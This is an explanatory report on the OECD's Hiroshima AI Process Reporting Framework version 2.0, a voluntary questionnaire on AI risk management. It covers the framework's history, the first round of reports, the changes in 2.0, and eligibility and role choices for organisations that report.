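# The OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, version 2.0

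## What the framework is and how version 2.0 was launched

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a public questionnaire in which organisations voluntarily describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum in Paris, runs it at the request of the G7, the group in which Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union coordinate policy. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, a day before the G7's digital ministers met there. Tech7 hosted the launch event. *techUK joins TECH7 Summit in Paris to launch joint statement* (Breare, 2026) describes Tech7 as an initiative of the digital trade associations of the G7 countries and the EU, begun in 2021.

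A participating organisation fills in an online form, starting with its role: model developer (it designs, builds and trains AI models), application developer (it builds products or services on AI models and offers them to others), deployer (it puts an AI application into real-world use), or several of these. The form then has seven sections of questions, many of which combine tick boxes with a short written description. For example, the question on finding vulnerabilities and misuse in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has boxes for internal red teaming (testing a system by imitating an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm), public benchmarks, incident reports and more than a dozen other practices. In a follow-up question, the organisation describes who approves a model or system for use, and on what evidence.

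The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full, under the organisation's name, on OECD.AI, where anyone can search the reports by keyword, country or reporting period. It states on the same page that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content beforehand. The reports are therefore self-descriptions in a common format, which helps readers compare what organisations say they do but provides no outside assurance that they do it.

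### From the Hiroshima summit to the first form

The framework takes its name from the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, where leaders directed their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. The date comes from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society organisation. On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed two documents for organisations that develop advanced AI systems: 11 Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct with 11 matching actions (G7, 2023).

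Both documents are voluntary. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asked organisations to follow the actions it listed while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, so it began as something of a stopgap. It had no means of showing whether anyone followed it, but the G7 promised in the text to develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others.

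G7 ministers acted on that promise in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, during Italy's presidency. In an annex on the Hiroshima AI Process, they committed to introducing tools for monitoring how organisations that have chosen to commit to the Code apply it. The G7's digital working group then called on the OECD to develop these tools. OECD staff supported the drafting of a questionnaire, and a task force of outside organisations informed the work. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the task force included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the companies that later completed the questionnaire had therefore helped shape it.

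A trial followed from 9 July to 6 September 2024. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. The G7 gave the OECD four tasks for the rest of 2024: map existing reporting schemes to avoid duplication, shorten the text where that mapping allowed, build an online interface, and propose a brand that would let the public recognise participants.

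The OECD opened the finished form, version 1, on 7 February 2025. It held the launch with the French government, in connection with that month's AI Action Summit in Paris (OECD, *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2025). The French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026) mistakenly dates the Hiroshima AI Process itself to the Paris summit, but only the reporting framework began there. In April 2025 the OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, which it called *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and by the end of the year the total had reached 25. In December 2025, at a meeting in Montréal, the G7's ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier for users to understand, as CAIDP notes.

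### The Code's 11 actions and the form's seven sections

The form exists to show how organisations apply the Code, so its questions make more sense with the Code at hand. In shortened form, the 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment.
3. Report publicly on systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
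4. Share information and report incidents, working with industry, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Develop, carry out and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, develop and deploy ways to authenticate content and show its provenance (where it came from, including whether AI made it), such as watermarks.
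8. Prioritise research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, notably climate, health and education.
10. Advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some actions are much more specific than others. In action 1, the G7 lists dangers for testers to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Action 3 calls for a transparency report for every significant new release. Action 9 concerns the purposes of AI, and an organisation could satisfy it in many ways.

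The form is organised into seven themes that together cover all 11 actions, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains. The table pairs the themes with the actions, using the action numbers printed in the form's headings for sections 1 and 2 and the action closest in subject for sections 3 to 7.

| Section of the form | Code actions |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
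| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 3 |
| 4. Organisational governance and incident management | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7 |
| 6. Research and investment | 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 9 |

Actions 1, 4, 6 and 10 appear in both of the first two sections. A reader who wants to know how a company handles technical standards, for example, may have to look in more than one section, and a company preparing its answers will need its security staff to help with more than the section that has "security" in its title.

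### Who does what

The framework's mandate comes from the G7, which wrote the Code and can revise it. Each year's presidency decides how hard to push the reporting. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The G7's mandate does not create a legal duty to report. In June 2025, CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability, but argued that voluntary commitments do not give the legal clarity that human rights protection needs, and urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law.

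Staff at the OECD Secretariat do the daily work, including receiving and publishing the reports. In the questions and answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat said it would check only that an organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that any links to supporting material work. The Secretariat may also ask for supporting information that stays private. Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the form go on a public list called the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Brand. The OECD states explicitly that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the Code.

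Japan promotes two groups around this core. The Friends Group, formed in May 2024, consists of governments that support the spirit of the process. It has grown well beyond the G7. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 countries and the EU in its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), with Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt among the newest. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) put the total at 66 by March 2026.

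The Partners Community, for companies, international organisations and others, began in February 2025 and had 38 members by March 2026. According to Brookings, a US think tank, its members help the Friends Group's governments put the process into practice and encourage AI developers to report. The work is mostly modest. In the Friends Group's action plan for 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others as leading an effort to share experience of AI governance on websites. It also lists itself, a Singaporean government agency and Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school that has filed reports, as joint leads of a study of how the Hiroshima process fits with other governance frameworks.

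Membership of either group is separate from reporting. A company can be a partner without filing a report, and reports go to the OECD.

### The 2026 pilot and the launch

The OECD announced a pilot of the revised form at the Friends Group meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Version 2.0 launched about ten weeks later. Organisations from seven countries took part in the pilot, covering all three roles (model developers, application developers and deployers). Individual experts also commented.

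The OECD (2026) announced four changes in its launch notice. The form became simpler and more structured, chiefly to help small and medium enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees. It now distinguishes between the three roles, so each organisation can concentrate on the questions relevant to it. It connects to the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, a public directory, so organisations can cite listed tools or add new ones as they answer. It also covers newer technology, including agentic AI, which refers to systems of AI agents that work together, each acting with some autonomy and using tools to reach a goal.

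The OECD said it made these changes mainly to widen participation. Version 1 reports had come mostly from large model developers, and the OECD wanted reports from "the broader ecosystem of AI developers and deployers". Its Deputy Secretary-General, Yasushi Masaki, said the streamlined process would support SMEs in particular. The OECD also hopes to make information comparable across organisations and reduce friction between the risk management schemes that companies already follow.

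Widening the framework in this way stretches its original purpose a little, because the G7 addressed the Code to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", not to small firms that put someone else's chatbot on their websites. Such firms can still be included because the Code's actions apply, where relevant, to the deployment and use of advanced systems as well as their design. But several actions, such as protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), have little relevance to a firm that holds no weights, so the OECD sorts the questions by role.

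In their declaration the next day, 29 May, the G7's digital ministers commended the new framework and backed efforts to broaden participation (G7, 2026). Japan's representative, Noriko Horiuchi, said the revision should be an opportunity to bring in more SMEs, according to the *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). The French hosts instead emphasised getting developers to share their risk management practices publicly.

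### The pledges

By launch day, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete a report on the new form. The OECD's published list has at least 55 names, including some of the best-known in the industry, such as Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral AI. It also includes a sizeable group of Japanese companies, among them Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, Rakuten and SoftBank, and a few large users of AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the online retailer Zalando.

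Much of the rest are small French technology firms, such as Jimini AI, Karavela.ai, reciTAL, Voxist and Wintics. The list therefore does not represent the world's AI industry, but it does suggest that the OECD's effort to recruit beyond the large developers had some effect, at least in the country that hosted the launch. Only about 15 of the organisations had filed a report in 2025, and about 40 were new. One of the new participants, Mistral AI, had helped inform the first version of the form as a member of the task force but did not file a report using it.

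The pledges were statements of intent, and the list did not reliably show who would file. Anthropic and the Japanese companies NTT and Hitachi, all of which reported under version 1, were not on the list but filed on the new form. The OECD published their reports on 2 October 2026, in a first batch of 31.

Organisations can submit a report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update it every year. The OECD originally encouraged them to submit by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analytical review. It says reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will feed into a forthcoming analytical report.

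## What the first round of reports showed and what version 2.0 changed

Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, was in use from February 2025 and had 39 questions in seven sections. One question needed only a yes or no (whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks), and the other 38 required free-text answers. The OECD set no page limit or format for the answers. Many questions had several parts. In 1e, for example, an organisation had to describe its risk metrics and their caveats, and say whether a diverse set of people could report vulnerabilities to it and whether it offered incentives for doing so.

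Version 2.0 keeps all seven sections and most of their topics. The OECD mainly changed how organisations answer, after a year of reports that were informative but hard to compare.

### Who filed in the first round

Published totals for the first round differ because people counted at different times. The OECD had added a 20th report to the first 19 by late June 2025, and its September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers those 20. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports available in late November 2025. A 25th followed by the end of the year. On its overview page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD mistakenly says that its 2025 analysis covered all 25, but the abstract of the analysis gives the number as 20.

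Participation had nearly stopped growing by then. CAIDP still counted 25 organisations on 4 May 2026, only six more than the original 19 about a year earlier.

Most participants were large organisations, and most came from Japan or the United States. In their table of the 24 reports, Bogen and colleagues list nine Japanese and seven American organisations. Canada and Germany had two each, while South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had one each. France, Italy and the United Kingdom, all G7 members, had none. Eighteen of the organisations were large enterprises, three were medium-sized and three were micro enterprises. None had between 10 and 49 employees. The six SMEs were also an unusual sample of small AI businesses, since one was a school and another advised clients on AI rather than developing it.

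### What the organisations said they do

The OECD's analysis is the main account of the practices in the first 20 reports, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Organisations typically combined numerical measures with expert judgement to identify risks, and many used red teaming or AI-assisted tools. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they would add safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and described more advanced methods for evaluating them.

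The organisations reported several layers of security. They tested systems in secure environments, released them in stages, filtered training data and moderated outputs. Many also described standard cybersecurity practices, such as hiring or assigning people to attack their own networks. Some had dedicated AI risk teams, specialised committees or board oversight.

Companies that sell to consumers published model cards or system cards, which describe what a model or system can do and where it falls short. Companies that sell to other businesses mainly gave such information in contracts, so a public report may miss much of what they tell their clients. Cooperation with academia and government was common, but engagement with civil society was less developed.

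The gap between policy and technology was largest for provenance. Most organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design. Far fewer used technical tools such as watermarks or cryptographic signatures, and the OECD (2025) found that use of these tools was limited outside some large firms.

These findings rest on the organisations' own descriptions. Larger firms plausibly do have more advanced practices, but that finding may partly reflect their having more people to describe their practices. The reports also varied widely, and *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, attributed this partly to the unstructured questionnaire.

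### What it was like to file

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people who had written the reports. The three researchers, from the University of Tokyo and two other Japanese universities, approached all 19 organisations in the first batch and interviewed 11 of them online in April and May 2025, for about 30 to 45 minutes each. Interviewees spoke anonymously and as individuals, which probably made it easier for them to complain.

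Many of the companies did not know what some questions were for or how much detail to give. They were unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies, and companies that both develop and use AI did not know which role to put first. Several found the form repetitive, too long and hard to complete. Some suggested a word or page limit after reading other companies' reports.

The amount of work needed to prepare a report varied greatly. Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new information and prepare documents. Several Japanese companies said the difficult part was explaining the process to internal departments and coordinating their contributions. But many interviewees said that preparing the report also led departments to talk to one another and built a shared understanding of who was responsible for what.

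The companies also wrote for different readers. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. A supplier writing for a client's engineers will give different details from a company trying to reassure consumers. The researchers proposed that each organisation name its intended audience at the start of its report, but version 2.0 has no field for this.

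The Tokyo study covers only large companies, seven Japanese and four American. The eight organisations that the researchers could not interview included every SME in the first batch. The complaints it reports about length and unclear wording therefore came from companies with policy departments. Small firms may well have found the form harder, but this study cannot show whether they did.

Bogen and colleagues found that smaller developers' reports gave detailed answers on risk assessment and testing but thin ones on governance. They also pointed out that a firm in a narrow part of the market may know little about the models it buys. Such a firm cannot answer a question on training data well, however much time it has. Some specialised firms thought the framework was meant only for developers of large models.

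### Why the reports were hard to compare

The study by Bogen and colleagues is a joint project of Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit that works on digital rights. They read the 24 reports, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed civil society representatives, practitioners from major developers and deployers, and people who had helped design the framework. They deliberately included people who had never filed a report.

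The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. This is a convenience sample, so its results do not represent everyone who works on AI. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, and awareness outside these networks was probably lower. The researchers also combined the reports, survey and interviews into one set of findings, so it is often impossible to tell how many people raised a particular complaint. Their figures on the reports are more reliable because anyone can check them.

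Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports, and all give Brookings general, unrestricted donations. The study says donations did not influence its findings. Co-author Joshua Meltzer contributed while at Brookings and had moved to an AI policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Karen Kornbluh, another co-author, is a former US ambassador to the OECD. These ties are relevant, although the study does criticise large developers.

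The reports totaled 500 pages and ranged from 9 to 60 pages each. Microsoft's was the longest, while Anthropic's had 10 pages. Length was a poor guide to content. The report from TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, had 43 pages even though the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on specific models, and one focused more on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six mainly as deployers, and ten took a mixed or other approach. Two answers on testing could therefore describe one company's policy for all its products and another's work on a single model.

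About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. Some large developers linked to their own policy documents instead of answering in the form, so companies with a lot to report sometimes gave the least detail. A linked page can also change or disappear, which makes it hard to track a company's practices from year to year.

The questions were part of the problem, because when the OECD asked whether an organisation did something, it often got little more than a yes. Companies generally wrote that they had policies on privacy but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data or prevented a model from revealing them. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from pilots and plans. They described red teaming but seldom gave error rates or benchmark results that would show how well their safeguards worked.

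The companies worried that if reports were easier to compare, someone could also rank them. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented a set of evaluation criteria with a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD, participants feared that rankings would penalise honesty and deter organisations from reporting. Ema and colleagues shared the concern, warning that companies might try to improve their scores instead of their transparency. They wanted any evaluation to take account of industry and cultural context.

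The objection has some force, since a company that openly describes a weakness could score below one that leaves it out. But the people objecting had an interest in the outcome. Bogen and colleagues noted that companies may resist comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They also noted that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if nobody can see that its practices are better. Comparing answers to one question at a time would avoid an overall score and still help a customer choose a supplier.

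### What version 2.0 did about the complaints

By September 2025, participants had asked the OECD for structured answer options and separate tracks for different roles. The Brookings study made similar recommendations in January 2026. Companies that had filed reports also helped with the revision. In its OECD blog post, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce says it contributed to the second version. The table lists six complaints alongside what the OECD changed.

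| Complaint about version 1 | What changed in version 2.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations did not know which role to write from | They tick their roles at the start, and labels show which roles each question suits | Met |
| Readers could not easily compare answers | Common tick boxes replace much of the free text, but organisations can still choose what the report covers | Partly met |
| Vague questions led to vague answers | Follow-up questions list the details to give, but there are no sample answers | Partly met |
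| SMEs lacked the staff or information to answer | There are tick boxes, "not applicable" options and boxes for security duties that a supplier handles, but no shorter form | Partly met |
| Readers could not see whether anyone had audited a report | No question covers this | Unmet |
| Organisations in some supportive countries could not report | The OECD announced no change to the eligible countries | Unmet |

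The role labels do more to show organizations which questions apply to them than to reduce their work. Of the 31 main questions in the new form, the OECD recommends 30 for model developers, all but one or two for application developers, and 22 for deployers. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model therefore has almost as many questions to consider as the company that trained the model. A company with several roles can select them all, but it gives only one set of answers, so readers may not know which role an answer describes.

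Comparability improved most where organisations choose from the same list, but the scope problem remains. In the questions on secure testing and privacy, organisations select every measure that applies to any AI technology they develop or deploy, so a company with 20 products can tick a box for a measure that applies to only one of them. The OECD also added an optional field for the organisation's size, which would help readers compare similar organisations.

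The new questions require more detail on some subjects than on others. An organisation must now say who can approve a deployment and who has final responsibility for decisions about AI risk, two points on which Bogen and colleagues had found the first reports weak. After most questions, it can also name the tools and metrics it uses, but these fields don't call for results, so it can cite a benchmark without giving its score. The OECD invites organisations to say whether their notices telling users they are dealing with AI are only planned or in testing, but it asks this almost nowhere else.

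The most useful change for small firms may be the option, in all four lists on cybersecurity, to tick a box saying that a model or infrastructure provider handles the work under contract. This lets an application developer honestly answer questions about servers or model weights it does not control. Bogen and colleagues had suggested going further, with a separate, lighter form for organisations with limited capacity, but the OECD kept one form for everyone.

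Bogen and colleagues also wanted readers to see whether anyone had independently audited any part of a report, who did it, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues thought audits might be better handled outside the framework. These positions are compatible because the OECD could ask about an audit without carrying one out. Version 2.0 lists independent auditors only among the groups with which an organisation might share incident reports or collaborate. An organisation can tick a box for third-party red teaming, but this refers to testing its AI, not checking the accuracy of its report.

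The complaint about eligibility concerned 13 countries in the Friends Group whose organisations could not take part. The changes the OECD announced at the launch did not add any countries.

### One question in both versions

Organisations both gained and lost from version 2.0's change to the question on finding risks. In version 1, they answered question 1b by describing in a single blank box how they identified and evaluated risks such as vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse throughout the AI lifecycle.

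Question 2 of version 2.0 has almost the same wording, with "both before and after deployment" added. Instead of an empty box, it has 17 named practices and an "other" option:

- **Testing:** internal red teaming, independent third-party red teaming, adversarial testing for technical vulnerabilities, public benchmarks, internal benchmarks and metrics, structured techniques for exploring a system's behaviour, and qualitative assessment.
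- **Wider assessment and research:** practices for identifying risks to vulnerable groups, impact assessments, internal research and external research.
- **Reports and monitoring:** vulnerability reports, incident reports and automated monitoring.
- **Newer concerns:** risks from the abilities of AI agents, risks from agents interacting with one another, and evaluation across languages and cultures.

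Suppose a company with 12 employees sells a customer service chatbot built on another developer's model. In version 1, it might have written a paragraph about trying to break the chatbot before release and reading customers' complaints afterwards. A reader would not have known whether it had also hired outside testers without mentioning it. Version 2.0 lists third-party red teaming as a box to tick, so an empty box is a fairly good sign that the company did not hire any. The OECD can also count how many organisations ticked each practice, which was difficult with the first round's 25 essays.

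The list also gives readers less detail. A developer that spends months on internal red teaming ticks the same box as the chatbot company that spent an afternoon on it. Organisations have to describe their practices only for the three newer concerns and for "other". For the rest, the list itself doesn't show how often they test, which systems they cover or what they find. Bogen and colleagues saw a similar weakness in version 1's yes-or-no questions.

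Two follow-up questions restore some of the detail. Question 2.A, on the decision to deploy, combines version 1's question on testing before release with part of its question on metrics. The organisation explains in 2.B how it uses incident reports after deployment. Version 1 required only a yes or no on incident reports, so the new form requires a longer answer here.

The OECD's downloadable copy needlessly repeats the question on whether national AI safety institutes are involved, which appears once under third-party red teaming and again after the list.

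### Whether the new form is shorter

The OECD (2026) called version 2.0 "streamlined" when it launched the form. A count of both questionnaires supports that description only in part.

| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions | 39 | 31 |
| Sub-questions | 8 | 43 |
| Main questions and sub-questions together | 47 | 74 |
| Required free-text answers | 38 | 19, at least 6 of them conditional |
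| Tick boxes for answers | One yes-or-no question | About 300 |

Version 2.0 has more questions to read than version 1. The number of main questions fell from 39 to 31, but the OECD moved much of the content into sub-questions. The total of 47 for version 1 is a little low, because its boxes often held several questions. Counting each one separately gives about 60, which is still fewer than in version 2.0.

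Version 2.0 requires much less writing. Version 1 had 38 text boxes and marked none of them as optional. Version 2.0 marks 19 as required, and an organisation can skip at least six of those if it answers "no" or "not applicable" to the preceding question. Another nine lettered text fields, and a table on the practices used at each stage of a system's life, are not marked as required, but they may not be optional, because the OECD requires an answer to every question. An organisation that answers "yes" throughout and fills in every lettered text field will write 28 answers, ten fewer than in version 1.

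Some of those answers have to cover a lot. In 7A alone, an organisation describes its overall approach to risk management, how its practices fit together, how often it reviews them and what prompts a review. The OECD also added subjects, including controls on AI agents and the publication of statistics on how people use AI.

Version 2.0 also reduced or reworded other content. Version 1 had two questions that referred to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Version 2.0 has one question on projects with public benefits and does not mention the goals. It also replaces the words "bias" and "disinformation" with "fairness", "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity". An organisation can still discuss bias under these headings, but readers can no longer expect every report to address it by name.

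The OECD's time estimate does not establish whether version 2.0 is quicker to complete. On a page headed as the version 2.0 pilot, the OECD says the form takes about three to four hours, depending on the information available and on internal coordination. But the page describes yes-or-no and open-ended questions and does not mention lists of boxes to tick. That description fits version 1 better, so the estimate may be left over from the old form.

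The Tokyo interviews suggest that checking and approving the answers took more work than typing them. A company still has to ask its security staff whether they use each measure, and its lawyers whether they are comfortable publishing the answer. Tick boxes may add to this checking, since someone has to confirm or reject practices that the company could previously have left out. Version 2.0 is probably quicker for a company with documents ready. A company that has never written down how it manages AI risks will find the form easier to fill in, but still has to do most of the preparation.

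The reports themselves may provide better evidence. At the end of section 3, the OECD invites organisations to estimate the staff time and annual expense of compliance. The question is optional, and it does not separate the time and expense of this form from those of other rules.

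## Deciding whether to report, and in which role

An organisation considering a report has to check whether it is eligible, decide whether it can accept the OECD's conditions, choose its role, and judge whether the benefits justify the work. An invented firm illustrates all four decisions. It has 30 employees in Belgium and sells law firms a research assistant that finds and summarises court rulings. The assistant runs on another company's model.

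### Who can report

An organisation must be based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of three conditions, which the OECD listed in its FAQ for version 1:

- The jurisdiction is a member country of the OECD.
- It belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that joined forces with the OECD in 2024.
- It is an Adherent to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence.

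These conditions overlap a good deal. Every OECD country is also in GPAI, which had 46 member countries after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD. Besides those two, the members from outside the OECD are Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. An Adherent is a government, inside or outside the OECD, that has signed up to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles and policy advice. A company can't qualify by endorsing the principles itself.

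The legal research firm is eligible because Belgium is an OECD member. An identical firm in Kuala Lumpur would not be, even though Malaysia's government belongs to the Friends Group. Bogen and colleagues found 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not report: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They recommended opening the framework to the whole group, partly because several of these countries have significant AI development.

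The figure of 13 is uncertain. It includes Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, which are in the EU, and Bogen and colleagues left open whether the EU's own adherence to the Recommendation covers organisations there. If it does, the figure falls to ten. The Friends Group has also grown since they counted, and some of the new members may be ineligible too.

Version 2.0 does not appear to have changed the jurisdiction rule. In its FAQ for the new form, the OECD still requires an eligible jurisdiction, and none of the four changes the OECD (2026) announced at launch concerns countries. The filing page's description of the framework as "open to organisations across the AI value chain" refers to what an organisation does, not where it is located.

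Governments can still make their own organisations eligible by joining one of the three groups. Indonesia, Thailand and Bulgaria are in the process of joining the OECD. Bulgaria's foreign minister told a member of parliament that the country had finished its reviews in 18 of 25 OECD working bodies, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA in *Bulgaria Has Completed OECD Reviews in 18 of 25 Working Bodies* (2026).

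The OECD does not explain in the FAQ what "based in" means for a company with offices in several countries. A company headquartered in Jakarta with a subsidiary in Singapore would be wise to ask the Secretariat before preparing a report.

Organizations of any size can report, including companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups. The word "advanced" adds no real technical requirement. The definition of advanced AI systems that Bogen and colleagues attribute to the OECD covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. An AI legal research assistant, for example, easily fits this definition.

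### What an organisation agrees to

An organisation must attest that, to the best of its knowledge, everything in its report is accurate at the time of submission. An honest mistake does not break that promise, but ticking a box carelessly might. Suppose the legal research firm's model supplier has hired outside red teamers. If the firm ticks "independent third-party red teaming" for that reason alone, readers will assume that outsiders tested the research assistant, when none did. The firm should either leave the box empty or explain whose testing it means.

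The OECD publishes every answer, so an organisation can't submit a section to the Secretariat in confidence. In a disclaimer on the version 1 portal, the OECD told participants to leave out confidential or proprietary data. The legal research firm should therefore leave out its clients' names and the terms of its supply contract. It can still tick the box to indicate that its supplier handles a security task under contract, because that reveals only that the arrangement exists.

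The OECD's press release for version 2.0 says organisations "are invited" to update their reports annually, but its FAQ says they must complete the form at least every 12 months. Reporting is voluntary, and the only sanction in the FAQ is removal from the HAIP Brand list, so the two statements are compatible if renewal is a condition of staying on that list.

The OECD may not have applied the 12-month limit strictly. Bogen and colleagues give mid-April 2025 as the deadline for the first round, so organisations that met it were due to report again before version 2.0 opened. CAIDP still counted 25 participants in early May. Either the early participants had renewed on the old form, or the OECD gave them extra time.

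Between yearly reports, the OECD can ask for a "complementary submission", which an organisation has to provide within a set time. The FAQ doesn't specify how long, or what would prompt a request. A small firm should at least make sure somebody reads the email account it registered with.

In return, an organisation that commits to the Code and completes the form gets its name, logo and report on the HAIP Brand page. The OECD may remove an organisation on any one of four grounds:

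- It was not based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the form for more than a year.
- It did not respond in time to a request for a complementary submission.
- It acted in a way that is not in line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge.

The last ground covers more than the attestation does, since the attestation covers only what was true on the day of submission. If the legal research firm reports that a lawyer checks a sample of the assistant's answers every week, then drops the practice three months later, its attestation was truthful but its conduct no longer matches its report. Dating such statements and filing an update when an important practice changes would help.

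It is less clear how the OECD would learn of a mismatch. The Secretariat does not verify the substance of reports, so the evidence would probably have to come from a customer, a journalist, a regulator or an employee. The FAQ doesn't set out a procedure for complaints or appeals. For most companies, the larger risk is probably that a client compares the public report with what the company does.

### Whether any question can stay blank

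In the FAQ, the OECD requires organisations to answer all questions, and the Secretariat checks that they have, but the form lets them leave some parts blank. Question 7, for example, has a table with a row for each stage of an AI system's life, and organisations can skip the stages that do not apply to them. The OECD also marks a few items as optional, including the organisation's size, the comment boxes and the estimate of compliance costs.

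The FAQ is probably the older text. In June 2026 the page still had the pilot's title, and its sentence on answering all questions is identical to the one for version 1, which had no such table. The best reading is that the form applies where it expressly allows a blank and the general rule applies everywhere else, since this makes sense of both instructions. The OECD has not confirmed this reading.

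An organisation can answer "not applicable", so the general rule is less demanding than it sounds. The OECD marks 28 of the 31 main questions with an asterisk, meaning "required". The exceptions are the table in question 7, question 11 on cybersecurity (although the tick lists under it do have asterisks) and question 13 on monitoring after deployment. Question 13 includes no permission to skip it, so an organisation should still answer it. It should also fill in lettered text fields without an asterisk, unless they follow from a "yes" that it did not give. Writing "not applicable" takes a few seconds and avoids a query from the Secretariat.

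### Choosing a role

An organisation must select at least one role before it reaches the questions, and it can select several. The options include "other", with a space to explain. The table shortens the OECD's definition of each role and gives the number of main questions the OECD recommends for it.

| Role | Definition | Recommended, out of 31 | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Designs, builds and trains AI models, including by choosing the training data and architecture | 30 | 26 |
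| Application developer | Builds applications or services that integrate AI models and makes them available to deployers | 30 | 18 |
| Deployer | Uses AI applications in a real setting, typically with day-to-day control over them | 22 | 3, 4, 8, 9, 12, 16, 18, 19, 28 |

The last two questions, 30 and 31, apply to every role. Leaving them out lowers each role's total by two but doesn't change the difference between roles. The application developer's total includes question 2, on finding risks. One of that question's three icons has no text label in the OECD's downloadable copy, but it is where the application developer's icon normally appears.

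Every question is recommended for application developers except the one about the sources of training data. Deployers can skip questions on exchanging incident reports, rewarding people who disclose problems, secure testing, intellectual property, training data, managing vulnerabilities, sharing evaluation results, other transparency methods and safety research. All five governance questions still apply to them, because the OECD expects any organisation that uses AI to know who is responsible for it.

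Some of these choices are debatable. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool is well placed to tell the maker when the tool fails, yet the OECD does not recommend question 3, on sending and receiving such reports, for deployers. It does recommend question 2, where deployers have to explain in 2.B how they use incident reports, including those from other organisations. The hospital would do well to answer question 3 too, and it may, because the label on each question allows others to respond where relevant.

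The rule on answering everything applies regardless of the labels. A deployer still has to respond to the nine questions, but can choose "not applicable" for each. Some follow-up fields are also marked as required, such as 18.A, for links to public information on training data, so the deployer may have to write "not applicable" again there. A company that only develops models must also answer question 26, on telling users that they are dealing with AI. That question has no "not applicable" box, so the company will have to use "other".

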